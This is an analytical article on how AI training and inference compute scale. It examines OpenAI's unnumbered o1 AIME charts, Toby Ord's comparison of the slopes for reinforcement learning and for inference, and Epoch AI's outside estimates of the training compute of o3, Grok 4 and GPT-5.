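The vertical axis of both charts shows o1's pass@1 accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question contest for strong US high school students. Pass@1 accuracy is the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt. Each AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can mark it and a guess almost never succeeds. The horizontal axes show compute on a logarithmic scale, so equal distances represent equal multiples. The left chart covers training compute, which OpenAI calls "train-time" compute, and the right chart covers inference compute, which it calls "test-time" compute.

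Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, says in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that each compute axis spans almost exactly a factor of 100. He also reproduces a later version of the charts, credited only to "OpenAI 2025", with relative compute figures that confirm the span.

"Train-time compute" is ambiguous because o1 went through both pretraining and reinforcement learning. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge read the left chart as showing the old pretraining paradigm. OpenAI's text equates the term with reinforcement learning, which is more plausible given the amounts of compute involved. If the axis counted all training compute, a hundredfold span would mean that o1's reinforcement learning had used at least 99 times as much compute as its pretraining. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning for early reasoning models used roughly 1 per cent as much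 compute as pretraining.

OpenAI's post also does not state whether the dots on the left chart come from separate training runs or from stages of a single run. The difference could matter, since readings from the middle of a run helped to mislead Kaplan and colleagues about the best model size in 2020. The post does not give the amount of reasoning o1 did at each dot on the left chart, or explain how OpenAI lengthened the reasoning on the right chart.

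In February 2025 OpenAI repeated this claim in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, reporting that both kinds of compute "consistently improved model performance" and again illustrating this with competition mathematics.

### The algebra of an unnumbered axis

A straight line on such a chart has the equation

A = a + b log₁₀ C

where A is accuracy in percentage points, C is compute, b is the gain per decade and a sets the height of the line. Suppose that someone measures compute in a different unit, so that C = kC′. The equation becomes

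A = (a + b log₁₀ k) + b log₁₀ C′

The slope b is unchanged, and only the constant is different. Removing the numbers from the axis has the same effect as withholding k. A reader can still learn the gain from ten times more compute, but not the absolute amount of compute involved.

The left chart can serve as an example. On Ord's reading, accuracy climbs from about 33 to 66 per cent over its two decades, or 16.5 points per decade. The axis could start at 10²¹ FLOP or at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the picture would be identical:

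| | Axis starts at 10²¹ FLOP | Axis starts at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per decade, b | 16.5 points | 16.5 points |
| Constant, a | −313.5 | −363 |
| Right-hand end of the chart | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| End of the next decade | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Time for that run on 100,000 chips | about 8 hours | about 340 days |

The last row assumes that each chip performs 340 trillion useful operations per second, the rate implied by DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. In both columns, the line predicts a gain of another 16.5 points from the next tenfold increase in compute. One developer could achieve that gain overnight, while the other would need one of the largest clusters in the world for most of a year.

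Even the slope can't be calculated without knowing how many decades the axis covers. A rise of 33 points is 16.5 points per decade if the axis covers two decades and 8.25 if it covers four, and without any marks the two cases look alike. Minor tick marks let a reader count the decades, because on a logarithmic axis they bunch up towards the end of each decade and then start again.

The missing unit in OpenAI's GPT-4 charts also affects only a constant. In L = aC^b + c, replacing C with kC′ multiplies a by k^b and leaves b and c unchanged. But GPT-4 appears on that axis, so readers know what fraction of GPT-4's compute each small model used.

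Without numbers on the compute axes, readers also can't compare costs between the two o1 charts. The left chart shows training compute, which a developer pays for once, while the right shows the compute used to answer questions, which it pays for with every question. The same distance along the axis could represent millions of dollars on the left and a few cents per question on the right.

### Zhang's reconstruction with o1-mini

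Outsiders cannot retrain o1, so they cannot put numbers on the left chart's compute axis. They could buy inference, however, and the researcher Hugh Zhang used OpenAI's API to rebuild the right chart with o1-mini, a smaller model in the same series.

Zhang used 30 AIME questions, the number in each year's two papers combined. The interface had no setting for reasoning length, so he stated a token budget in the prompt and asked the model to keep to it. He then had to work out how many tokens it had actually used. OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought, partly for competitive advantage, but still charged customers for the hidden tokens, so dividing the price of a query by the price per token gives the number used. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, a charge of 16 cents means 16,000 tokens.

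Varying the reasoning budget in the prompt produced a rising curve like OpenAI's, with numbers on the compute axis. The curves stopped matching at the upper end because, past a certain length, o1-mini did not reason for longer however large a budget the prompt allowed. To extend the curve, Zhang sampled many answers to each question and took the most common one, but accuracy soon levelled off.

The reconstruction shows that an outsider can recover part of a hidden axis from a price list. However, it gives tokens rather than FLOP, and the FLOP per token depend on the number of active parameters, which OpenAI has not published for o1-mini. A chain of 10,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in a model with 10 billion active parameters and ten times as much in one with 100 billion. The sample was also only 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a single pass at 50 per cent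 accuracy has a standard error of about 9 points.

Nobody can repeat the test now, because OpenAI has since retired o1-mini from the interface.

### Straight lines and exponential costs

The January 2025 essay *Scaling inference* described the right chart as a new scaling paradigm in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Ord examined what that means for cost in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, published by Forethought the same month.

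Most familiar charts with a logarithmic scale have it on the vertical axis. A chart of Moore's law, for example, shows the number of transistors on a chip growing exponentially and makes this look like a modest straight line. The o1 charts have the logarithmic scale on the horizontal axis, which does the reverse: it makes diminishing returns look like steady progress. Solving the equation for compute shows why:

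C = 10^((A − a)/b)

The compute required grows exponentially with accuracy. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 30 percentage points, each further 10 points requires about 2.2 times as much compute, or about 4.6 times as much if the tenfold increase adds 15 points.

This corrects a common misreading of the charts, but the pretraining laws also have steeply diminishing returns, so the pattern is not unique to reasoning models. Percentage points on AIME also do not measure value. A user may gain much more from a model that solves 80 per cent of hard problems than from one that solves 20 per cent, even at a hundred times the price.

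Ord also questioned whether the right chart shows anything beyond brute force. *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study of repeated sampling, had ordinary language models try each problem many times, up to thousands, and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. On several benchmarks, the share of problems solved also rose in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis between about 20 and 80 per cent, so a straight line is not evidence that a method is efficient. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, and his main reason was how long OpenAI had taken to develop it, but he found little in the published data to confirm this.

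To settle the question, a developer would have to plot its model alongside a brute-force baseline and human performance over the same range of compute. The Forethought essay distinguishes three kinds of improvement that the chart could show. A line shifted to the left means the compute needed for every score has fallen by the same factor. A steeper line means each further gain needs a smaller multiple of compute. A higher plateau means the model can solve problems that no amount of compute could solve before. OpenAI's charts contain one series each, so they allow none of these comparisons. Ord applied the same test to o3, o1's successor, whose high-compute version cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person could solve for $3.

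### Ord's comparison of the two slopes

In October 2025, Ord returned to the charts in *How Well Does RL Scale?* to compare their slopes. This is possible even without numbers on the compute axes because the two panels have the same vertical scale and the same span of compute. Ord found that the line for reinforcement learning (RL) is about half as steep as the line for inference. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy from about 33 to 66 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised it from about 20 to 80 per cent.

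Ord concluded that raising accuracy from 20 to 80 per cent would take a 10,000-fold increase in compute through reinforcement learning and a 100-fold increase through inference. The 10,000-fold figure depends somewhat on how one extends the line. If accuracy rises by exactly 16.5 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a 60-point gain takes 3.6 such increases, or a factor of about 4,300. But accuracy must stay between zero and 100 per cent, and Ord assumes that the straight stretch is the middle of an S-shaped curve. One way to allow for this is to use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, which turns the standard S-curve into a straight line.

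| | RL compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in accuracy over two decades | 33 to 66 per cent | 20 to 80 per cent |
| Gain per decade | 16.5 points | 30 points |
| Compute multiple for 20 to 80 per cent, straight line | about 4,300 | 100 |
| Compute multiple for 20 to 80 per cent, S-curve | about 11,000 | 100 |

The S-curve gives a result close to Ord's 10,000, so his rounding is reasonable, though the difference between 4,300 and 11,000 shows how much a small choice matters when the answer is an exponent. A later OpenAI training chart, extending the series to o3, rises from about 26 to 88 per cent over four tenfold increases in compute, or 15.5 percentage points for each.

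Increases in RL and inference compute give the same gain when b_RL log k_RL = b_inf log k_inf, where b is the slope for each kind of compute and k is the factor by which it grows. If b_RL is half of b_inf, then k_inf is the square root of k_RL, so multiplying RL compute by ten gives the same gain as multiplying inference compute by about three.

Ord checked the rule against charts of accuracy by number of tokens. OpenAI states that o3 used an additional order of magnitude of training compute, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on two other benchmarks. However, OpenAI has not published GPT-5's RL compute, and Ord infers from this result that it was probably ten times o3's, so the result cannot also confirm the rule.

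More evidence supports the inference slope. Ord found nearly the same rise, from 20 to 80 per cent for a hundredfold increase in inference compute, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of AIME. He found a roughly similar rise for several OpenAI models on a set of visual puzzles. He notes that for some models and benchmarks, scores level off below 80 per cent or follow a different slope, often a shallower one.

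Scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) can be worthwhile even if the slope is shallow. If a developer's RL compute is 1 per cent of its pretraining compute, multiplying it by ten raises total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.10 times pretraining. By the rule above, the developer would otherwise have to triple the compute used for every answer to get the same gain. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times pretraining, a factor of 5.5. Ord argues that the early gains needed little extra compute for this reason, and that later gains will need more. His calculation depends on the share of compute devoted to RL, which can't be read from the chart because its compute axis has no numbers.

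Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord also calculated that an equal improvement from reinforcement learning (RL) alone would take a million times more RL compute. He starts from an estimate that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth a thousandfold increase in inference compute, then doubles the three orders of magnitude to six. One of the two studies behind that estimate is about board games. If a hundredfold increase in training compute were worth only a hundredfold increase in inference compute for language models, the same calculation would give 10,000 instead of a million. Ord calls the result an educated guess, and it deserves much less confidence than the slopes.

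### Replies to the comparison

Ord linked the poor scaling of reinforcement learning to how little a model learns from it. In pretraining, the model is corrected on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and then be told only whether its answer was right. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

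One reader of the essay pointed out that a constant disadvantage, however large, cannot explain a shallower slope. If every FLOP of reinforcement learning contributes only as much as a ten-thousandth of a FLOP of pretraining, the whole line shifts to the right and b does not change, by the same algebra as for the unnumbered axis. For the slope to fall, learning must become less efficient as training goes on. Ord replied that he had meant the connection loosely, and accepted that this explanation did not quite fit.

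Their exchange produced a better candidate. During reinforcement learning, a model's attempts tend to grow longer. Ord cited DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, whose attempts grew roughly in a straight line from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over some 8,000 steps. If the length of an attempt is proportional to the number of steps n taken so far, then the total compute C is proportional to n². Suppose also that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps:

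A = a + b log n = a′ + (b/2) log C

Growth in the length of attempts would by itself halve the slope against compute. Ord observed that this could explain the whole gap with inference only if inference compute scaled as effectively as pretraining compute, which contradicts the exchange rate in his own essay. He also called the assumptions fairly large. But the argument is still a reason to think that the slope depends partly on how OpenAI trained o1, and that a developer who limited the length of attempts might get a steeper one.

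The same reader suspected that the problem sets were another cause. RL compute started very low, so at first developers could add compute more cheaply than they could write more problems. A model that trains on too few problems becomes good at those and improves less on the test. As compute becomes expensive, better problems become more worth paying for, and the slope could recover somewhat. The reader still expected RL to scale worse than pretraining, but by a power of 1.5 to 2 instead of the 3 in Ord's calculation.

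Others objected to treating the two kinds of compute as interchangeable. Ord's rule gives the amount of inference that would match a given amount of reinforcement learning, but a model without that training may never reach the same score, however long it runs. On this view, the main purpose of reinforcement learning is to raise the level at which longer reasoning stops helping. Ord largely agrees. He had found earlier that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from using much longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one case, and that the gain at a fixed length was small. But he concludes from this that developers who pay for the training must then pay for the longer answers as well.

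The o1 charts are not enough to decide between these views. If o1's answers became longer as training progressed, the left chart combines the effect of better reasoning with the effect of more reasoning. Separating the two effects would take a chart of accuracy against RL compute at a fixed number of tokens per answer, which OpenAI did not include.

### One contest and one model

All of the slopes for reinforcement learning above come from AIME, and Ord knew of no OpenAI training curves for any other benchmark. OpenAI did publish scores for o1-preview, an early version of o1, and for o1 itself after further training. These give two points on each of several curves:

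| Test (pass@1) | o1-preview | o1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 44.6 | 74.4 | +29.8 |
| MATH, competition problems | 85.5 | 94.8 | +9.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 73.3 | 77.3 | +4.0 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 92.3 | 90.8 | −1.5 |

The same additional training raised the score on one test by 30 points and slightly lowered it on another. Part of the reason is that MATH and MMLU left little room for improvement, but this does not apply to GPQA. On HackerRank Astra, a set of software projects, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports a gain of only about 3 points, to 63.9 per cent. OpenAI does not give the ratio of the two models' training compute, so none of these changes can be converted into a slope. They do show that a slope measured on AIME cannot be assumed to hold for other tests. ARC Prize, which runs a contest based on visual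 puzzles, likewise noted that o1's scores in its contest were modest while its mathematics scores were impressive.

AIME also suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a program can check every answer. OpenAI found that people preferred o1-preview to the older GPT-4o by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but did not prefer it on some natural language tasks.

The slope for inference varies with the way a developer uses the compute. OpenAI published three AIME scores for o1 whose relative costs are easy to work out:

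- With one answer per problem, o1 scored 74 per cent.
- With 64 answers per problem and a majority vote, it scored 83 per cent.
- With 1,000 answers per problem and a learned scoring function to choose among them, it scored 93 per cent.

Voting over 64 answers uses 64 times the compute of a single answer and adds about 9 percentage points, or 5 per tenfold increase in compute. Using a scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers adds about 6 points per tenfold increase, even without counting the scoring function's own compute. Both figures are far below the 30 points per tenfold increase that Ord read from the chart. The ceiling at 100 per cent explains part of the difference, but in log-odds the slope for voting is still only about a fifth of the chart's, and the slope for the scoring function about a third. Longer reasoning and repeated answers are therefore different ways to use inference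 compute, and a curve for one does not predict the gains from the other.

The rules of a test also matter, as OpenAI's entry in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics shows. The programming contest has a maximum score of 600 points and allowed 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and generated 10,000 candidate solutions for each problem. Submitting 50 candidates at random would have scored 156 points on average, and OpenAI's selection procedure raised this to 213. When the company submitted all 10,000, outside the contest rules, the score was 362, just above the gold medal threshold. Generating 200 times as many candidates therefore added 57 points when OpenAI had to choose which 50 to submit, and 206 when it could submit them all.

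Ord argues that no rival's models scale notably better than OpenAI's, but he has to infer this from their similar performance because developers usually keep their training curves confidential. Similar scores do not establish his claim. In the equation A = a + b log₁₀ C, two developers can reach the same accuracy (A) with different slopes (b) if their starting points (a) or compute (C) also differ, and the public charts omit both.

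## Estimating the training compute of o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5 from outside

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute in two main ways. If they know its active parameters (N) and training tokens (D), they can apply C ≈ 6ND. If they know the hardware, they can multiply the number of chips by the chips' peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the run achieved. OpenAI and xAI have not published all the inputs to either method for o3, Grok 4 or GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, has tried to make up for the missing information using charts, comparable models, cluster sizes and executives' remarks.

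### The chart for o3

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1. At the launch, it showed a chart of both models' AIME scores against training compute. The final o3 had ten times the compute of o1 on this chart, but the presenters did not explain which kind of compute they meant.

Epoch AI concluded that the axis most likely counts only reinforcement learning (RL) compute. The first point on the chart is an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and it scored around 25 per cent. If the axis counted all training compute and o3's total were 10²⁶ FLOP, the early version would have used 10²² FLOP, about a thirtieth of what GPT-3 took in 2020. A model with so little training would almost certainly fail at AIME, which was difficult for leading models until late 2024. OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 with most of their pretraining missing, for no obvious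 purpose. If the axis counts only RL, every version of o1 can start from the same fully pretrained model, and a score of 25 per cent after very little RL is unsurprising.

This reasoning is convincing about the kind of compute, but it gives only a ratio. Converting "ten times o1" into FLOP requires a figure for o1's compute.

### Three models with known training details

Epoch AI looked for that figure in three reasoning models whose developers had disclosed more. All three did impressively on benchmarks, and two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, scored about as well as o1. The bottom row of the table shows what o3's RL compute would be if o1 had used the same amount as each of the three.

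| | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | DeepSeek | Nvidia | Microsoft |
| RL compute | about 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP | about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Share of the base model's pretraining | about 20 per cent | under 1 per cent | under 0.01 per cent |
| Implied RL compute for o3 | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The R1 figure comes from Ege Erdil, who estimated in Epoch AI's newsletter that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens during RL at a cost of around $1 million. R1 starts from DeepSeek-V3, so it has 37 billion active parameters. For a model with N active parameters, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and learning from it about 6N, or 8N in total. For R1's 2 trillion tokens, that comes to 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, in line with Erdil's estimate.

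For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Nvidia reported 140,000 hours on H100 chips. Epoch AI assumed that each chip ran at 30 per cent of its 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Nvidia generated the attempts with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast, so those hours could correspond to up to twice as many FLOP.

Phi-4-reasoning went through only 90 steps of RL. At each step it made eight attempts at each of 64 problems. Epoch AI estimated by eye, from a graph in Microsoft's technical report, that a typical attempt was 10,000 tokens long. That makes about 460 million tokens in total. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 14 billion parameters would need about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

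R1's figure is about 15,000 times Phi-4-reasoning's, a gap of more than four orders of magnitude. Nearly all of the gap comes from token count, since R1 generated more than 4,000 times as many tokens. The gap between Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning is smaller, but still more than three and a half orders of magnitude.

The gap exists mainly because Nvidia and Microsoft fine-tuned their models before RL on written-out reasoning, much of it produced by other reasoning models. Nvidia used output from R1, and Microsoft from OpenAI's o3-mini. A model that has already imitated thousands of good solutions needs much less trial and error. OpenAI had no earlier public reasoning model to copy when it developed o1, so its RL compute was probably much closer to DeepSeek's than to Microsoft's.

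R1 is therefore the best reference point, but an estimate based on it could still be far off. o1 is probably the larger model, since it costs much more to run, and a larger model needs more FLOP for every token. It is also unclear which company trained more efficiently. DeepSeek had fewer chips and so more reason to use them efficiently, while OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023.

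Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a January 2025 essay that all developers were still spending little on RL, that raising the amount from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to reach hundreds of millions and then billions. Epoch AI uses a price of about $6 million for DeepSeek-V3's 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, $1 million buys about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the estimate for R1. Amodei did not say that he had a particular model in mind, and he could presumably only guess at his rivals' budgets.

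Epoch AI concluded that the RL compute of o1, and most likely of o3, was below that of the largest training runs of the time, but probably not by many orders of magnitude. Those runs exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI did not settle on a number for o3.

The starting level determines how long RL compute can keep growing tenfold every few months. Once RL takes up most of the training budget, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget, which Epoch AI put at about four times a year. If o3 used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for RL and growth continued at ten times every four months, RL would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. From 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, it would take nearly two years. Epoch AI expected the slowdown within about a year, which assumes RL had less than a factor of 1,000 left to grow. It added that a shortage of suitable problems could end the growth sooner.

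### What counts as reasoning compute

Part of the disagreement between the anchors is about definitions. "Reasoning compute" usually means the computation in the RL stage, but a model may acquire much of its reasoning through fine-tuning on another model's solutions. The teacher's training then contributes to the student's ability without appearing in the student's total. Llama-Nemotron Ultra shows how much this can matter:

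| What the total includes | Compute |
|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra's own RL | 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| The above and R1's RL | 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| The above and the pretraining of R1's base model | about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The largest total is 27 times the smallest. It attributes too much compute to Nvidia, since R1 had many other uses, but leaving out R1, the teacher, altogether attributes too little. Developers have no agreed rule for dividing the teacher's compute between them.

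The compute used for research is also unknown, and even the relatively open developers do not publish it. A developer may run many parallel experiments to find out which problems and scoring methods work, and Epoch AI notes that these could use far more compute than the final run.

Some differences in definition cancel out when a developer reports a ratio. If OpenAI leaves out the compute used to generate attempts for both o1 and o3, both totals shrink by about the same factor, and o3's total is still about ten times o1's. Other differences change the ratio. Suppose o1 used one unit of compute for RL and one for producing written-out reasoning, and o3 used ten and one. The increase is tenfold if only RL counts and 5.5-fold if both count. OpenAI has not explained how it measures training compute for reasoning models.

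Since then, models that generate training data for their successors have made the boundary harder to draw. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under EU law, lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated synthetic data for Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026. The summary gives no amounts, so outsiders can't work out how much of the earlier models' training to attribute to Astra under any definition.

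### xAI's claims about Grok 4

Only a few months after o3, a developer claimed to have scaled RL as far as pretraining. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company's launch announcement of 9 July, makes three statements about compute:

- xAI used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, to run RL "at pretraining scale".
- New infrastructure and algorithms made its training six times as compute-efficient.
- The run used more than ten times as much compute "than had been used previously".

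None of these is a figure in FLOP, and each is ambiguous. "Previously" could refer to xAI's own Grok 3 Reasoning or to any company's model. The efficiency gain could mean that each chip performed more useful operations per hour, in which case xAI needed only about 1.7 times as many GPU-hours to get ten times the FLOP. It could also mean that the model learned more from each FLOP, so that ten times the compute had the same effect as sixty times the compute under the old methods.

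The announcement includes a chart that tracks, during training, Grok 4's pass@1 accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many fields. As in OpenAI's o1 charts, the horizontal axis is labelled "Compute" and has no units.

A more specific slide at the launch presentation appeared to show that Grok 4's RL used as much compute as its pretraining, and that Grok 3 and Grok 4 had the same amount of pretraining. This slide had no units either, so it is unclear whether the equal amounts were of FLOP, GPU-hours or cost.

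Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which would occupy all of Colossus for about 51 days. It based the estimate on what was known about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up since then. Epoch AI said the estimate was very uncertain because xAI's public statements were often vague.

The same analysis gives a cost of $490 million and electricity use of 310 gigawatt-hours. Epoch AI derived both figures from the number of H100-hours, so they don't independently support the estimate. At about $2 an hour, 246 million hours cost $492 million. Multiplying the hours by a chip's maximum power draw of 700 watts, then adjusting for other equipment, cooling and typical load, gives about 315 gigawatt-hours. If xAI used half as many hours, both figures would be double the true values.

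Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some observers think xAI has completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but it calls that figure dubious and says other estimates are closer to 10²⁶. Fitting 10²⁷ FLOP into the 246 million H100-hours that Epoch AI estimated would require every chip to sustain 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, more than its 16-bit peak. So either xAI used many more hours, or it did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, or the run was smaller than 10²⁷ FLOP.

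### Equal GPU time and unequal FLOP

Even if xAI's slide is right and RL took as much GPU time as pretraining, RL may have used far fewer FLOP. In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. In RL, the model writes its attempts one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip reads the model's active parameters from memory again for every new token.

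When a model generates one attempt at a time, an H100 spends more time reading parameters from memory than calculating. The chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits but can read only about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, so it needs to perform roughly 300 operations per byte read to reach full speed. A 16-bit parameter occupies two bytes and is used in two operations per token, or one operation per byte. The chip would therefore have to generate about 300 attempts in parallel. Long attempts make this harder because each one needs its own memory for the tokens generated so far.

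Grok 4's prices give a rough idea of the difference. xAI charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A model processes input in parallel, much as in pretraining, and generates output one token at a time, as in RL. Both take about 2N FLOP per token. If the prices reflect GPU time, a chip performs about a fifth as many FLOP per hour when generating output as when processing input.

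Suppose that xAI divided Epoch AI's 246 million hours equally between the two stages, and that pretraining ran at 40 per cent of peak speed:

| | Pretraining | RL |
|---|---|---|
| H100-hours | 123 million | 123 million |
| Share of peak speed | 40 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Compute | 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Under these assumptions, xAI could fairly describe its RL as being at pretraining scale even though the RL used only a fifth as many FLOP as pretraining. The estimated ratio for DeepSeek-R1 is about the same, though nobody has described its RL that way.

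A factor of five is probably somewhat high. RL also includes the steps in which the model learns from its attempts, and these use the chips about as efficiently as pretraining does. Prices also include profit and may follow what rivals charge. But any substantial difference in speed makes a statement about RL's share of compute incomplete unless the developer states the unit.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

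OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Training compute had increased a hundredfold between earlier numbered GPT models.

The organisation's separate estimate for GPT-5 has a median of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and assumes that RL took between 10 and 200 per cent as much compute as pretraining. That range is a guess about an undisclosed quantity, so the split between pretraining and RL is very uncertain. If the total were exactly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the low end of the range would put pretraining at 4.5 × 10²⁵ and RL at 0.45 × 10²⁵, while the high end would put pretraining at 1.7 × 10²⁵ and RL at 3.3 × 10²⁵.

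GPT-4's training probably used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Transformer cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, indicating that GPT-4 was trained on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, and running at a third of their peak speed, those chips would perform roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. The median estimate for GPT-5 is therefore only two or three times GPT-4's compute.

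According to Epoch AI, until 2024 developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Reasoning techniques then made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining, with a hundredth of the additional compute. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a developer could match a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of conventional post-training by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new methods.

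This explains how OpenAI could manage with less compute, but not why it didn't also apply the new methods to its biggest model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because RL on a larger model is slower and needs more experiments, and good training problems take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI gives this less weight because OpenAI could have trained a large model and used it to train a small one.

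A shortage of chips may have mattered as much. Under the old pattern, GPT-5's pretraining would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have needed about half of them for three months to do this. It also needed GPUs to serve customers and run experiments. If chips were the constraint, the pause in pretraining growth is weak evidence about whether more pretraining would have helped. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, likewise argued that pretraining would resume growing once gains from reasoning became as expensive as gains from pretraining.

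It is more certain that GPT-4.5 used more compute than GPT-5 than that any of the numbers are right. Epoch AI's illustration puts the cost of GPT-4.5's pretraining at $200 million, while a footnote puts the model's cost slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. At the price of DeepSeek-V3's compute, these amounts would buy about 1 to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or two to five times the median estimate for GPT-5. Epoch AI also notes that the tenfold saving is based on limited data and depends on the benchmark.

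A small model can also take a lot of compute to train. Training a model with 250 billion active parameters on 300 trillion tokens would take 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nine times Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5. OpenAI is unlikely to have used that many tokens, even with repetition, but only OpenAI knows how far it overtrained the model.

"Training compute" here covers only the final run. Including experiments would probably reverse the order of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute overall to develop than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

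### What the comparison implies for the scaling laws

GPT-5 does not contradict the pretraining laws, because they predict pretraining loss, which developers measure before RL begins. The 2022 equation predicts losses of 1.80 and 1.85 for Epoch AI's illustration, with budgets of 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger model should be slightly better at predicting text. That may well be true, since GPT-5's coding scores do not measure text prediction.

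To refute such a law, someone would have to show that GPT-4.5's pretraining loss was well above the curve OpenAI had fitted to smaller models trained the same way. OpenAI has published neither the loss nor the curve. Disappointment with GPT-4.5 is evidence about how much users gain from a loss that is 0.05 lower, and whether they would gain more from RL at the same price, rather than about the law itself.

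The comparison does undermine the looser habit of ranking models by total training compute, which treats a FLOP of pretraining as equal to a FLOP of RL. In Epoch AI's illustration, two models perform equally well although one used nine times as much training compute. If a developer then added slightly more RL compute to the other model, it would perform better despite using far less compute in total.

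Other models of the period fit this pattern. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but did not clearly beat them. Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 either, despite its larger training run. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result without the algorithmic work that rivals had done. These comparisons involve different companies, data and methods, so they cannot isolate the effect of compute, but they show that the ranking of models by compute no longer matched their ranking by ability.

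Benchmark scores have become a weaker clue to how much compute a developer used, because a small model that has learned from a larger one's reasoning can score highly with little training compute of its own. This can affect which models are singled out as compute-intensive. When Epoch AI looked for models trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP, it chose candidates partly by whether their benchmark scores matched those of the weakest models known to be above that level, and then estimated their compute.

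### GPT-6 Astra as a test of the forecast

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model, which Epoch called GPT-6, would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch argued that RL compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up much of the total budget, after which further progress would again require larger training runs. OpenAI was also about to start using far more chips. Epoch acknowledged that shortages of good pretraining text or problems with RL might prevent this increase.

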